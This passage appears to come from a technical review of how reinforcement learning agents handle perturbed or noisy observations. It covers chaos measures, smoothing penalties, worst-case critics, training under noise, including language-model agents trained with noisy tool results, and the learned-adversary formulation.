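A misread observation changes one action, and that action puts the agent in a slightly different true state than it would have reached. The difference may grow even if every later observation is correct.

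The maximal Lyapunov exponent λ measures this growth. If two copies of a system start a tiny distance d apart, the distance after t steps is roughly

d · e^(λt)

The copies come back together if λ is negative. If it is positive, they separate exponentially until they are as far apart as the system allows. A system is chaotic if λ is positive and its motion stays within a limited region. The Lyapunov time, 1/λ, is the time in which an error grows by a factor of about 2.7. *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes it as the horizon beyond which predictions of the state become effectively meaningless.

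*Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Young and Pugeault, 2024) measures these exponents for agents trained on true states in seven deterministic simulated control tasks. Young and Pugeault trained three agents per task with each of three algorithms: SAC, TD3 (a successor to DDPG) and Dreamer V3, which learns a model of the environment and trains its policy on predicted futures. To estimate the exponents, they shifted the starting state by 0.0001 in each direction and tracked the differences over 1,000 steps.

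On the simple tasks (moving a point to a target, and balancing or swinging up a pole), SAC and TD3 had negative exponents, meaning their agents cancelled small errors. On the four tasks with a walking or running body, all three algorithms produced chaotic motion. In one test with SAC, changing the walker's initial torso angle by 0.0005 degrees made the motion diverge noticeably after about 50 steps, and the total reward varied considerably.

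Dreamer V3 had a Lyapunov exponent of 0.161 on the walking task. If this is a rate per step, the Lyapunov time is about six steps, and an error of 0.0001 would grow to 1 in about 57 steps. On the running task with the two-legged cheetah, the exponent was 0.034, and the same growth would take about 270 steps.

An agent that took no action had an exponent of zero on every task, and Young and Pugeault conclude that the trained policies create the instability. They are right, but the comparison doesn't show that a policy could walk equally well without being chaotic. A walker that takes no action presumably ends up lying on the floor, where an error has little effect.

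Chaotic motion doesn't always reduce reward. Two walkers can be at different points in their stride and still walk equally well. Dreamer V3's motion was chaotic even on the pole-balancing task, but its reward was stable because the pole stayed in a region where the reward is high. On the walking and running tasks, the rewards were chaotic too, and a policy that did well on average could do badly from a few starting points. An adversary could search for perturbations that lead to those bad outcomes.

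To reduce the chaos, Young and Pugeault changed Dreamer V3's training to penalize predicted futures for spreading apart. They still trained on exact observations, then tested with Gaussian noise on every reading. The penalty improved reward under noise on four of six tasks, but the improvements did not closely match the changes in the exponent. On the task of standing still, the exponent fell from 0.169 to 0.065, but the reward under noise stayed about the same. On the pole swing-up task, the exponent rose from 0.015 to 0.024, yet the reward under noise improved. This may be because the new agent was better at the task overall, since its reward without noise also rose.

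*Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a related test on two systems that are themselves chaotic, including the Lorenz equations, originally a simplified model of atmospheric convection. PPO controllers for both systems lost more performance as observation noise increased. A bonus for random actions during training reduced the loss, but only up to a moderate bonus strength.

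## Is it enough to make the clean-trained policy smoother?

If a clean-trained policy fails because its network reacts sharply to tiny changes in its input, an obvious remedy is to train the network to react less. Zhang and colleagues did this in their 2020 methods, SA-PPO, SA-DDPG and SA-DQN, by training on true states with a smoothing regulariser that penalises the policy when its action changes within the perturbation set B(s). Later researchers usually compare their methods with these three. The penalty works very well on Atari games with small perturbation budgets, but its results on simulated robots range from excellent to useless.

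### The bound behind the method

The penalty comes from a theorem about how much return an adversary can take from a fixed policy. The theorem measures a change in behaviour by the total variation distance D_TV between the policy's action probabilities at the true state and at the perturbed observation:

max over s of [V(s) − Ṽ(s)] ≤ α · max over s and over ŝ in B(s) of D_TV(π(·|s), π(·|ŝ))

α = 2 · [1 + γ / (1 − γ)²] · R_max

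Here V is the policy's value without perturbation, Ṽ is its value under the worst adversary, and R_max is the largest absolute reward for one step. If the action probabilities are constant within every B(s), the right-hand side is zero and the adversary cannot lower the policy's value.

With γ = 0.99, the constant α is about 19,800 times R_max. Every return lies between −100 and 100 times R_max, so no loss can exceed 200 times R_max, and the bound is informative only when D_TV stays below 200/19,800, or about 1 percent. The proof omits a factor of 1/(1 − γ) from one term. Restoring it raises α to 2/(1 − γ)², or 20,000, times R_max, which makes no practical difference.

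That condition is very strict. A Gaussian policy violates it once its mean action shifts by 2.5 percent of its standard deviation. DQN always takes its highest-valued action, so its D_TV is either 0 or 1, and the bound is informative only if no allowed perturbation changes the action.

A better proof would not give a much stronger guarantee, because any guarantee that covers all environments has to allow for cases like the following. An agent earns 1 per step until it makes one particular wrong move, after which it earns −1 per step forever. With a discount factor of 0.99, an adversary that makes the agent choose that move 1 percent of the time reduces its return from 100 to about −0.5. The theorem gives a reason to penalise changes of action, but only experiments can show whether the penalty works.

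### From the bound to a penalty

For PPO, Zhang and colleagues replaced D_TV with a quantity that is easier to compute, the Kullback–Leibler divergence D_KL, using the inequality D_TV ≤ √(D_KL / 2). For PPO's bell-curve policies, this divergence depends only on how far apart the means μ(s) and μ(ŝ) are, relative to the covariance matrix Σ, which gives the penalty

R_PPO = ½ Σₛ max over ŝ in B(s) of (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))

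The sum runs over the states in the agent's latest batch of experience. The training program multiplies it by a weight κ and adds it to PPO's usual loss.

The MAD test maximises the same expression that appears inside the maximum. SA-PPO in effect trains the agent against that test, so a good MAD score is weak evidence of robustness. The theorem also requires a limit on the largest change at any state, whereas the penalty adds up changes at the states the agent visited. A policy with a low total can still change sharply at a rarely visited state, and an adversary may be able to steer the agent there.

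DDPG's policy is deterministic, so D_TV would be 1 for any two different actions. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by treating each action as if it had a little Gaussian noise. For small changes, D_TV is then proportional to the distance between the two actions, and SA-DDPG penalises that distance.

For DQN, the aim is to keep the top-ranked action on top. Let a*(s) be the action with the highest Q-value at the true state, and let c be a small positive margin:

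R_DQN = Σₛ max{ max over ŝ in B(s) and a ≠ a*(s) of [Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*(s))], −c }

Suppose the best action for the leaning pole is to push right, but at the worst nearby observation the network gives "left" a value of 5.0 and "right" 4.7. The penalty is 0.3, and training will raise the value of "right" relative to "left" at that observation. Once "right" leads by at least c everywhere in B(s), the penalty has no further effect.

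The formula protects whichever action ranks first at the true state, even if that ranking is wrong. A strong penalty can therefore preserve mistakes that ordinary training would have corrected.

### Finding the worst nearby observation

Each penalty contains a maximum over B(s), which the training program has to find for every state in every batch. One way is to search by gradient. For PPO and DDPG, an ordinary gradient search starting at ŝ = s would not move, because the change in action and its gradient are both zero there. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) solves this by adding random noise to each step. SA-DQN can use ordinary projected gradient descent. Either search may miss the worst observation, which makes the penalty too small.

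The alternative is to calculate limits on what the network can output for any input in B(s). Suppose two sensor readings are 0.5 and 0.2, each may be off by 0.1, and a unit in the first layer computes twice the first reading minus the second. Its output must lie between 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5 and 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1. The next layer takes these ranges as its inputs, and the calculation is repeated for each layer up to the action.

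The final range may be too wide, but it includes every possible output. Training that lowers the range's upper limit therefore also limits the true maximum. Zhang and colleagues used a more refined version, convex relaxation, which takes a constant factor more computation than running the network once.

The limits also provide certificates, which are proofs that no allowed perturbation would change the agent's action in a given frame. Zhang and colleagues could certify every frame their SA-DQN agent played on Pong, which guarantees the score of those games, but only 47.5 percent of frames on RoadRunner, another Atari game. The remaining frames may be safe too, since the calculated ranges are often wider than the real ones.

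RADIAL-RL (Oikarinen and colleagues, 2021) builds its penalty directly from such limits. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the method as reducing the overlap between the range of Q-values the current action could have under perturbation and the ranges of the other actions. In that paper's tests with pixel changes of 1/255, a RADIAL agent scored 33.3 on the game Freeway under gradient attack and 1342 on BankHeist, compared with 30.0 and 1232 for SA-DQN trained with convex relaxation. RADIAL took 12 hours to train and SA-DQN took 27.

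### The first results

The table shows the results Zhang and colleagues reported in 2020 for agents trained with convex relaxation. Each pair of numbers gives the reward without perturbation, then the lowest reward under the paper's attacks.

| Task | Algorithm | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | DDPG | 1000 / 92 | 1000 / 1000 |
| Hopper | PPO | 3168 / 734 | 3704 / 1224 |
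| Walker2d | PPO | 4620 / 914 | 4487 / 2076 |
| Humanoid | PPO | 5271 / 884 | 6401 / 4690 |
| Pong | DQN | 21 / −21 | 21 / 21 |
| Freeway | DQN | 34 / 0 | 30 / 30 |
| BankHeist | DQN | 1308 / 56 | 1235 / 1232 |

With the penalty, the pole stayed up for the full 1,000 steps of every test episode. The method of finding the maximum mattered, since an agent trained with SGLD kept the pole up for only 423 steps on average. On Humanoid, a simulated body with 376 state coordinates, the penalty raised the reward even without an attack.

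These tests did not include learned adversaries. When Zhang and colleagues added them in 2021, SA-PPO still earned far more reward than plain PPO on HalfCheetah (3028 against −660) and Ant (2511 against −872). But without perturbation, SA-PPO's reward on HalfCheetah was only 3632, about half of plain PPO's 7117. On Hopper, the learned adversary reduced SA-PPO's reward to 1076.

Zhang and colleagues tried strengthening the smoothness penalty by training SA-PPO on Hopper with a range of weights κ up to 1.0, but none matched the worst-case reward of their adversary-trained agents. At the largest weight, the reward without perturbation fell to 1436. Some loss is unavoidable with a penalty that strong, because the smoothest possible policy behaves the same way whatever it observes.

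This is good evidence that there is a limit to how much smoothing helps on Hopper, but it doesn't show that training against an adversary caused the higher scores. The adversary-trained agents that beat SA-PPO's score of 1076 also had an LSTM memory. They scored 1224, or 1772 with a smoothing penalty added. The adversary-trained agent without memory scored 976, slightly below SA-PPO, although the paper's text describes it as better.

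### The case that the clean-optimal policy is already robust

Smoothing almost eliminated the loss on three Atari games. Li and colleagues argued in 2024 that the optimal policy on true states can also be the best policy under attack, so robustness need not reduce reward. This is the best explanation for the Atari results and the strongest argument for keeping true states in training.

Their argument depends on a condition that they call the consistency assumption of policy. Let Q* be the optimal Q-function on true states, and let B*(s) be the part of the perturbation set in which the best action is the same as at s:

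B*(s) = { s′ in B(s) : argmaxₐ Q*(s′, a) = argmaxₐ Q*(s, a) }

The assumption is that B*(s) = B(s) for every state s, meaning that no allowed perturbation can make a state look like one that calls for a different action.

Under this assumption, the clean-optimal policy earns its full return from every starting state, whatever the adversary shows. So a single memoryless policy is best for all of them, unlike in the three-state example.

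Taken literally, the assumption fails in almost any task with a continuous state. Suppose every two states are connected by a chain of steps no longer than ε. Under the assumption, the best action can't change at any step, so it must be the same in all states. In pole balancing, for example, the best push would always be in the same direction. In their 2025 version, Li and colleagues avoid this problem with the restricted adversary described earlier.

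They estimate that the states where the restriction matters fill a volume of order εᵈ, where d is the number of state coordinates. This would be right if ties between actions occurred only at isolated points. But if the best push is left in one region and right in the next, the ties form a boundary between them, and the volume near a boundary shrinks only in proportion to ε. Suppose the pole's best push depended only on its lean, and the lean were normally distributed around upright. With the 0.3 budget, 24 percent of states would then be close enough to the boundary for an adversary to reverse the push.

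Atari games suit the argument much better. Changing pixels by one brightness level doesn't turn a screen with the ball on the left into one with the ball on the right, so the valid screens are not connected by small steps. The assumption is plausible at a budget of 1/255, and the near-perfect scores under attack support it.

Even where the assumption holds, ordinary training on true states may not find the robust policy. The 2024 paper's own method, CAR-DQN, searches for harmful observations during training, much as SA-DQN does. For a stored step from s to s′ with action a and reward r, its loss is

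max over ŝ in B(s) of | r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(ŝ, a) |

CAR-DQN computes its target from true states but trains the Q-function to match that target even at the worst nearby observation. It also gives more weight to the steps in a batch with the largest errors. Its loss uses the same target as ordinary training, so unlike SA-DQN's penalty, it doesn't keep an action on top merely because it currently ranks first. On RoadRunner, with gradient search for both methods, CAR-DQN scored 43,286 under attack and SA-DQN scored 20,482.

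Li and colleagues trained agents on different measures of error to test their theory that the largest error matters more than the average. The table gives the agents' rewards under a gradient attack. The first two rows are for ordinary training, without any search for nearby observations. The third is for training that keeps CAR-DQN's search but weights all steps in the batch equally.

| Training loss | Pong | Freeway | BankHeist | RoadRunner |
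|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | −21.0 | 0.0 | 27 | 0 |
| Average squared error | −21.0 | 21.7 | 19 | 0 |
| Search, equal weights | 20.7 | 30.9 | 1316 | 36,760 |
| Full CAR-DQN | 21.0 | 33.2 | 1357 | 48,230 |

They take the difference between the first two rows and the last as support for the theory. The third row suggests more narrowly that most of the improvement comes from the search within B(s), and that a plain average over the visited states is good enough once the search is in place. The extra weight on large errors matters mainly on RoadRunner. The clean-optimal policy may well be robust in these games, but the agents learned it only when their training included perturbed inputs.

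### Adding the long-term cost of a mistake

Smoothing also has the weakness on physical tasks that it keeps the robot's steps steady but does not train it to choose the wide bridge over the narrow one. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, make the same point with an agent that walks home past a bomb. A smooth policy changes its action only slightly under attack, but if the path runs right beside the bomb, a slight change is enough to make the agent hit it.

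Their method, WocaR-RL, keeps the smoothing penalty and adds a second critic that estimates the policy's return under the worst attack. For each next state s′, the method works out the set A_adv(s′) of actions that some observation in B(s′) could make the policy take. The new critic then learns towards the target

r + γ · min over a′ in A_adv(s′) of Q_worst(s′, a′)

Both s and s′ are true states from ordinary experience, so the agent never acts on a perturbed observation and there is no need to train an adversary. Liang and colleagues proved that repeated updates of this kind converge to the policy's exact value under the worst adversary. In the three-state example, the clean-trained policy has a worst-attack value of 0 in every state, which is what it earns under that attack.

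For a neural network, the method computes A_adv from the same kind of limits on the network's outputs as before. A_adv may include actions that no attack could cause, so the target tends to be pessimistic. The policy then learns to raise its value under the worst attack as well as its ordinary value, which can lead it to choose a different path. The method also strengthens the smoothing penalty in states where the choice of action matters most.

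Liang and colleagues reported that their method earned 20 percent more worst-case reward on the walking task than the best adversary-trained method of the time, with about half the training samples. Their agent learned to lower its body as it walked, which smoothing alone does not encourage.

### Results against stronger adversaries

In 2025, Nakanishi and colleagues also tested Robust-PPO and Robust-SAC, which are PPO and SAC with the 2020 smoothing penalty. The table gives each agent's lowest average reward across all tests.

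| Task | PPO | Robust-PPO | WocaR-PPO | SAC | Robust-SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 871 | 1528 | 1575 | 2979 | 2947 |
| Walker2d | 540 | 281 | 3791 | 337 | 5180 |
| HalfCheetah | −128 | 2839 | 1566 | −51 | 2026 |
| Ant | −404 | 3196 | −637 | −1953 | 68 |

Robust-SAC's 5180 on Walker2d and Robust-PPO's 3196 on Ant are the best worst-case results of any method in the comparison, including those that train against an adversary. But on each of these tasks, the same penalty did badly with the other algorithm. Robust-PPO earned less on Walker2d than PPO without any penalty, and Robust-SAC earned only 68 on Ant. So a good result with one algorithm is little reason to expect one with another. Each entry comes from a single agent, so training luck may explain part of the difference.

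WocaR's extra critic helped PPO greatly on Walker2d but not on Ant, where WocaR-PPO did worse than plain PPO. Nakanishi and colleagues also tried combining WocaR with SAC, but the combination didn't perform consistently across the four tasks.

Robust-PPO's failure on Walker2d would have been easy to miss because it appeared only in the two tests with SAC-trained adversaries. It averaged 293 and 281 in those tests and earned at least 3967 in all the others. The standard deviation in both failed tests was about 900, which is what one successful episode out of twenty would produce.

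Smoothing was more dependable against random errors. Under uniform noise on Ant, plain SAC earned 996 and Robust-SAC earned 6117, close to its 6790 without noise. On HalfCheetah, Robust-SAC lost only 4 percent of its reward to the same noise, but the smoothing penalty had already reduced reward on true states from 10,985 to 6350. Plain SAC still earned slightly more under that noise, 6411 against 6127, so on HalfCheetah the penalty helped only against an attacker.

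## Does it help to train directly on perturbed observations?

With a smoothing penalty, the agent still acts on true states throughout training. A more obvious remedy is matched training, where the agent also sees perturbed observations while it learns, so it experiences what happens when it misreads the state. Compared with agents trained only on true states, some agents trained this way did better both with and without perturbation, but others did worse in every test, even against the perturbations they had trained on.

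### The grid of training noise and test noise

The ideal experiment trains agents at several noise levels, including zero, and tests every agent at every level. The results form a grid with a row for each training level and a column for each test level. For the robot that has to cross a river by a narrow or a wide bridge, the best possible training would give this grid:

| | Tested on true states | Tested on perturbed observations |
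|---|---|---|
| Trained on true states | 10 | 2 |
| Trained on perturbed observations | 6 | 6 |

The two agents in a column receive equally good information during the test, so any difference between them comes from training. In the right-hand column, matched training recovers the whole mismatch loss of 4. The drawback appears in the left-hand column, where the robot trained on perturbed observations takes the wide bridge even though it can see well enough to cross the narrow one.

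Suppose instead that both scores in the second row were 0. Taking the wide bridge earns 6 in either test, so training failed to find a much better policy. A low score on true states is therefore a useful warning that the agent has learned badly, at least when the noise is random and centred on the true state.

Many experiments test each agent only at the noise level it trained on. If scores fall as that noise level rises, the cause could be missing information, poor learning or both.

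### Early failures

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues compared their smoothing methods with PPO agents attacked on half or all of their training steps. Each pair of numbers below gives the reward without an attack, then the lowest reward under the paper's attacks.

| Task | Ordinary PPO | Half of steps attacked | All steps attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3168 / 734 | 174 / 42 | 6 / 4 |
| Walker2d | 4620 / 914 | −11 / −12 | −113 / −115 |
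| Humanoid | 5271 / 884 | 234 / 98 | 141 / 113 |

The Hopper agent that was attacked for half of its training saw true states the rest of the time, but it still earned a reward of only 174 when tested without an attack. Under the kind of attack it had trained on, it earned 69, while ordinary PPO earned 1799. Missing information can't explain that gap, because both agents faced the same kind of perturbation with the same budget.

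The training attack was a poor choice because it minimised V(ŝ), which does not necessarily lead the agent to a harmful action. The attack also changed whenever the critic changed, so the same true state produced different observations during training. These results are strong evidence against this training method, but weaker evidence against matched training in general.

Training DDPG agents with an attack on every step hurt their performance less, but it didn't make them more robust on most tasks. On the pole task, the trained agent still balanced the pole for all 1,000 steps when tested without an attack, but under attack the pole fell after 82 steps, compared with 92 for ordinary DDPG. On Hopper, training under attack reduced the reward from 3302 to 973 when the agent was tested without an attack, and from 606 to 24 when it was tested with one.

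DQN failed differently. When half of its training frames were attacked, it learned to play Atari games reasonably well but remained fragile. On Pong, it scored 10.1 without an attack and −21, the lowest possible score, with one. On BankHeist, its score fell from 1126 to 9 under attack, while ordinary DQN's fell from 1308 to 56. SA-DQN uses perturbed observations only in its penalty, and the version trained with convex relaxation kept almost all of its reward under attack on both games. Robustness therefore depends greatly on how perturbed observations are used in training.

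### Noise that prevents learning

Random noise is milder than an attack, so training on it might do less damage. In *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection*, Glossop, Panerati and colleagues (2022) tested combinations of random noise in training and deployment on a pole-and-cart task where the agent must hold the cart at the centre of the rail. The reward for each step is exp(−cost), where the cost grows with the squared distance from the target position and with the force used. The average reward is near 1 when balance is almost perfect and near 0 when the system is far from its target nearly all the time.

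Agents trained without noise coped well with independent random errors in their observations. The researchers then trained PPO, and a method that uses a population of adversaries, for a million steps at various noise levels. With observation noise in training, the average reward dropped to nearly zero, as in the imagined grid whose second row is 0 and 0. Agents trained without noise could balance the pole with noisy readings, so the agents trained with noise must have failed to learn.

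Glossop and colleagues suspected that a million steps might be too few, so they trained PPO for up to two million. They did this only for noise in the dynamics (random forces on the pole), and the extra training did not help. Too little training could still explain the results for observation noise. They suggest that the agent cannot learn the behaviour of the pole and of the noise at the same time.

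Variation in training does not always prevent learning, though. In a supplementary experiment, PPO agents trained with randomly chosen pole lengths and masses, but accurate observations, were tested with noise on observations and actions. Their average errors were 0.35 to 0.63, depending on how widely these properties varied, compared with 2.53 for ordinary PPO. The ordinary agent's error had a standard deviation of 5.96, so a few dropped poles probably account for much of the difference.

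*Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) investigated why noise disrupts learning. Bordne and Biedenkapp trained SAC for a million steps on three simulated tasks: making a two-legged walker run, a four-legged robot run and a humanoid walk. Even mild observation noise sharply reduced SAC's reward on the four-legged and humanoid tasks.

Bordne and Biedenkapp suspected a loss of plasticity, meaning that a network gradually becomes less able to learn from new data. Random errors should average out over many samples, but a network that fits its earliest samples too closely may never correct the errors it learned from them. To measure plasticity, they shifted the network's outputs by random amounts, trained it briefly to match the shifted values, and calculated the fraction of the error that this training removed.

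They also tested two remedies, periodic resets and layer normalisation. Resets replace the weights of the policy and critics with random ones every 200,000 steps, after which the networks relearn from stored experience. Layer normalisation rescales the signals inside a network to keep them in a steady range. Each remedy alone, and the two together, improved the final reward on the two harder tasks but not on the two-legged walker. Averaged over the tasks, the advantage of resets over plain SAC grew with observation noise, and resets worked better without layer normalisation.

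On the four-legged task with the most noise, plain SAC's Q-values grew out of control. This can happen because critics learn partly from their own estimates, so overestimates can compound. On the humanoid task, the Q-values stayed stable, yet all four versions of SAC ended with about the same score at the highest noise level. On the two-legged walker, noise left the networks more plastic on average. Loss of plasticity therefore explains only some of the damage from noise, and the evidence for it is strongest on the four-legged robot.

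Bordne and Biedenkapp don't state whether their test episodes were noisy. They very likely were, because the scores are relative to the best result at each noise level and the authors treat some loss at higher noise as inevitable. If so, each agent was tested only at the noise level it was trained on. They present the drop in SAC's reward as confirming that noise does more harm in training than in testing, but the study includes no agent trained without noise and tested with it, so the drop could instead reflect information lost to the noise.

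Comparing SAC with and without resets separates two causes of lost reward: missing information and failure to learn. At any given noise level, both versions receive equally noisy observations, so missing information can't explain why resets help. Where resets raise the reward, at least that much of plain SAC's loss came from a failure to learn.

### When clean training wins

*The Indoor-Training Effect* (Bono, Madan and colleagues, 2024) describes cases in which agents trained without noise beat agents trained with noise, even when the test is noisy. It compares them to a tennis player who may learn the strokes faster indoors, without wind, even if the match will be outdoors. The researchers built 60 versions of three simplified Atari games, PacMan, Pong and Breakout, on small grids. Some versions added random amounts to the transition probabilities, so that a move occasionally led to a position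 that the normal rules would not allow. Others changed an opponent's behaviour, for example by letting PacMan's ghosts teleport.

The researchers tested both agents in the altered game, but trained one there and the other in the original game. Each agent used a table of Q-values and learned by playing 1,000 games, and the results were averaged over 500 agents. In many versions of all three games, the agent trained in the original game did better in the altered one.

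Which agent did better depended partly on what the two had explored. When both had tried nearly the same actions in the same states, the agent trained in the original game usually did as well or better. When the altered game led to situations that the original didn't, the agent trained in the altered game tended to do better. Bono and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.43 between the difference in exploration and the reward gap for PacMan. As they define the gap, a positive correlation would contradict their conclusion, so they presumably calculated the gap with the opposite sign.

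The indoor-training effect is only indirect evidence about perturbed observations, because the noise changed what happened next in the game and the agents always saw the true state. With unlimited training and suitable settings, tabular Q-learning finds the best policy for a fixed environment, so an agent trained without noise could not beat one trained in the noisy game when both are tested there. The effect is therefore best explained by limited training. Noise makes each sample less informative, so an agent can learn more from 1,000 games without noise than from 1,000 with it.

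### Language-model agents that gained from noise

The clearest success for noisy training comes from a different kind of agent, the language model. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act under Noise*, trained language models to carry out tasks such as returning a customer's purchase or ordering food. The agent talks to a simulated user and calls software tools, for example to look up an order. Their method, NoisyAgent, adds noise to both the user's behavior and the tools' results. Users may be vague, change their minds or add irrelevant details. Tools may report an error, cut off their output, give wrong information or return too much.

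Only the tool noise fits the definition of a perturbed observation, since it alters the reported result of a call. The user noise changes how the user behaves. Chen and colleagues kept each task's underlying goal the same, so that the noise would make the task harder but not impossible.

The training algorithm runs many attempts at the same task, and another model judges whether each attempt succeeded. It then makes the choices in successful attempts more likely. The strength of the push is the advantage of the attempt:

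advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

At most half of the attempts contain noise, and the clean and noisy attempts form separate groups. Suppose three of four clean attempts succeed but only one of four noisy ones does. In a single group of eight, every success would have an advantage of 1 and every failure −1. With separate groups, the noisy success has an advantage of 1.73 and each noisy failure −0.58. The agent therefore learns more from the rare success under noise and less from failures that the noise made likely.

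Training starts without noise. When the success rate under noise comes within five percentage points of the rate without noise, the program makes the noise more severe and applies it to more attempts. A training schedule that gets harder as the agent improves is called a curriculum.

Chen and colleagues trained two sizes of the Qwen3 model and tested them on six types of task. Compared with the same algorithm without noise, NoisyAgent raised the success rate by 1.25 to 7 percentage points in noisy tests and by 0.5 to 3 points in clean tests. For the larger model on airline tasks, the success rate rose from 39 to 46 percent in noisy tests and from 46.5 to 49.5 percent in clean tests.

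The improvement under noise is convincing. The gains on clean observations are less certain, because many are only a point or two and the four repeated test runs don't measure how much scores would vary if the models were retrained. But clean scores rose for both models on all six types of task, so noisy training at least did no visible harm.

An additional experiment with the smaller model on food delivery tasks comes close to the ideal grid. The table gives success rates in percent.

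| Training | Tested without noise | Tested with noise |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 13.75 | 11.75 |
| No noise | 21.25 | 16.00 |
| Noise in every attempt | 14.75 | 13.25 |
| Noise in some attempts, fixed difficulty | 21.50 | 20.00 |
| Noise in some attempts, rising difficulty | 22.25 | 21.50 |

In the table, the agent trained with noise in every attempt did worse than the clean-trained agent in both tests and barely better than the untrained model, a failure like that of Glossop and colleagues. The agent trained on a mixture of clean and noisy attempts did better than the clean-trained agent in both tests. Increasing the noise during training added only 1.5 points under noise, so most of the benefit came from the mixture. The third row may exaggerate the mixture's benefit, because the schedule relies on clean attempts to judge when to increase the noise, and an agent without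 clean attempts can't have followed the same schedule.

On noisy retail tasks, the noise-trained agent called tools less often than the clean-trained agent (11.4 times per task versus 13.7), so it did not succeed simply by trying more often. It did write almost twice as much text. In one example, both NoisyAgent and the untrained model correctly identified the items a customer wanted to return, but the untrained model then started recommending desk lamps, while NoisyAgent processed the return. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in 78 percent of the 23 retail tasks that only NoisyAgent solved. Because this comparison is with an untrained model, it doesn't show how much of the change came from noise and how much from reinforcement learning.

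### What could reconcile the results

A plausible explanation for many of the failures is that noise corrupts the values from which the agent learns. Consider a simple critic that multiplies a list of measurements x by a list of weights w. After receiving reward r and seeing the next measurements x′, it updates its weights with step size α:

w ← w + α (r + γ w·x′ − w·x) x

The expression in brackets is the gap between the critic's target and its current estimate. An error in x′ alters the target, while an error in x alters both the estimate and which weights the update changes. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2021) proved in *Exploring the Training Robustness of Distributional Reinforcement Learning against Noisy State Observations* that this procedure still converges under noise if the noise meets a condition beyond the usual one.

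Sun and colleagues also found a reason some critics may tolerate noise better. When a critic minimises squared error, the sensitivity of its loss to the input grows with the size of the error, so one very bad observation can have a very large effect. A distributional critic instead predicts how likely the return is to fall in each of several ranges. For a common version of this design, they proved that the sensitivity has a fixed limit, whatever the size of the noise. This difference matters most when perturbations are large, because a small perturbation budget also limits the effect on an ordinary critic.

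This explanation fits the runaway Q-values on the four-legged robot. It also fits the success of NoisyAgent, whose training algorithm has no critic that noise could corrupt and scores each attempt by its final result. But corrupted values can't be the full explanation, because agents trained alongside a learned adversary can become more robust even though their critics receive only perturbed observations.

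Lack of memory is another possible cause, since an agent that sees only the latest reading can't average out the errors. Ozan, Nóvoa and colleagues (2025) note in *Data-assimilated model-informed reinforcement learning* that the gap between the best memoryless policy and the best policy on true states can be arbitrarily large. A language model sees the whole conversation, so it can compare a suspicious tool result with earlier ones. Lack of memory doesn't explain the failure on the pole task, however, because memoryless agents trained on true states balanced the pole under noise.

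The agent's skill at the start of training may also matter. NoisyAgent began with a language model that could already complete some tasks, and it added noise gradually. The agents of Glossop and colleagues, and those of Bordne and Biedenkapp, had to learn to balance or walk from noisy observations alone. An untrained agent rarely succeeds even without noise, so the extra failures caused by noise can leave it with almost nothing to learn from.

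### Limiting the strength of the perturbations

If perturbations can be too strong to learn from, we can limit them during training, but one fixed limit may not suit every state. On open ground, a robot can recover from a large position error, but on the narrow bridge a small one may send it into the river. With a limit low enough to be safe on the bridge, the robot learns little from the perturbations elsewhere.

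Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, therefore adjust the strength state by state. For a true state s and action a, let Q_clean be the best achievable return without perturbation, Q_worst the best achievable return against the strongest allowed attack, and Q_attack the best achievable return against the attack under consideration. The attack is acceptable if

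Q_attack(s, a) ≥ Q_worst(s, a) + α (Q_clean(s, a) − Q_worst(s, a))

Here α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of the return must remain achievable. If Q_clean is 10, Q_worst is 0 and α is 0.6, an agent that responds as well as possible must still be able to earn 6. Every allowed attack is acceptable when α is 0, but only mild ones remain acceptable as α approaches 1.

Nobody knows these best returns for a complex task, so the method uses neural networks to estimate them for a slightly older copy of the agent. At each step, it tries 40 possible perturbation strengths and finds the largest that meets the condition. It then draws the strength at random so that 99 percent of draws fall below this limit. A critic-guided gradient search sets the direction of the perturbation.

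Schott and colleagues tested the method on HalfCheetah. They trained SAC on true states for 20 million steps, then continued for 30 million under attack. For comparison, they continued training other copies of the agent at either a constant attack strength or strengths drawn uniformly from a range. Agents trained at a constant strength did well when tested near that strength, but less well at much weaker or stronger ones. Training at random strengths protected agents over a wider range. Agents trained with the adaptive method at α = 0.6 earned more than both at every strength in the main test, and kept more of their reward when observations were unperturbed. Under other attacks, agents trained for one particular strength sometimes did slightly better at that strength.

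Even the constant-strength agents became robust to the attack they trained on, so matched training can work without an adaptive limit. Unlike the PPO agents of 2020, these agents could already run when the attacks began, and their critics learned from unperturbed observations. The experiment doesn't show which advantage mattered more.

The experiment also doesn't show how much the state-by-state adjustment contributes. The random draw makes the average perturbation only about 22 percent as strong as the limit, so the agent trains mostly on mild perturbations with an occasional strong one. A comparison using the same mixture of strengths in every state would show whether the adjustment helps. The evidence comes from one task with three training runs per setting, and the tests did not include a learned adversary.

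## What does training against a learned adversary add?

Most of the training attacks described so far follow the gradient of a critic, so an agent can learn to resist attacks found that way and still fail against attacks found by another method. A learned adversary improves along with the agent. Training against one makes agents much more robust on several standard tasks, but it usually needs far more experience, and a smoothing penalty often contributes as much to the improvement as the adversary does.

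### The adversary's decision problem

As in the strongest attack tests, reinforcement learning can find the worst adversary once the agent's policy is frozen. Zhang and colleagues define the adversary's MDP precisely. When the adversary shows ŝ in state s, the agent reacts to ŝ, so the next state follows with probability

p̂(s′ | s, ŝ) = Σₐ π(a | ŝ) p(s′ | s, a)

and the adversary's expected reward is the agent's with the sign flipped:

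R̂(s, ŝ) = −Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) R(s, a, s′)

In the three-state example, reporting state 1 correctly to the clean-trained policy costs the adversary 1, while reporting it as state 2 costs nothing.

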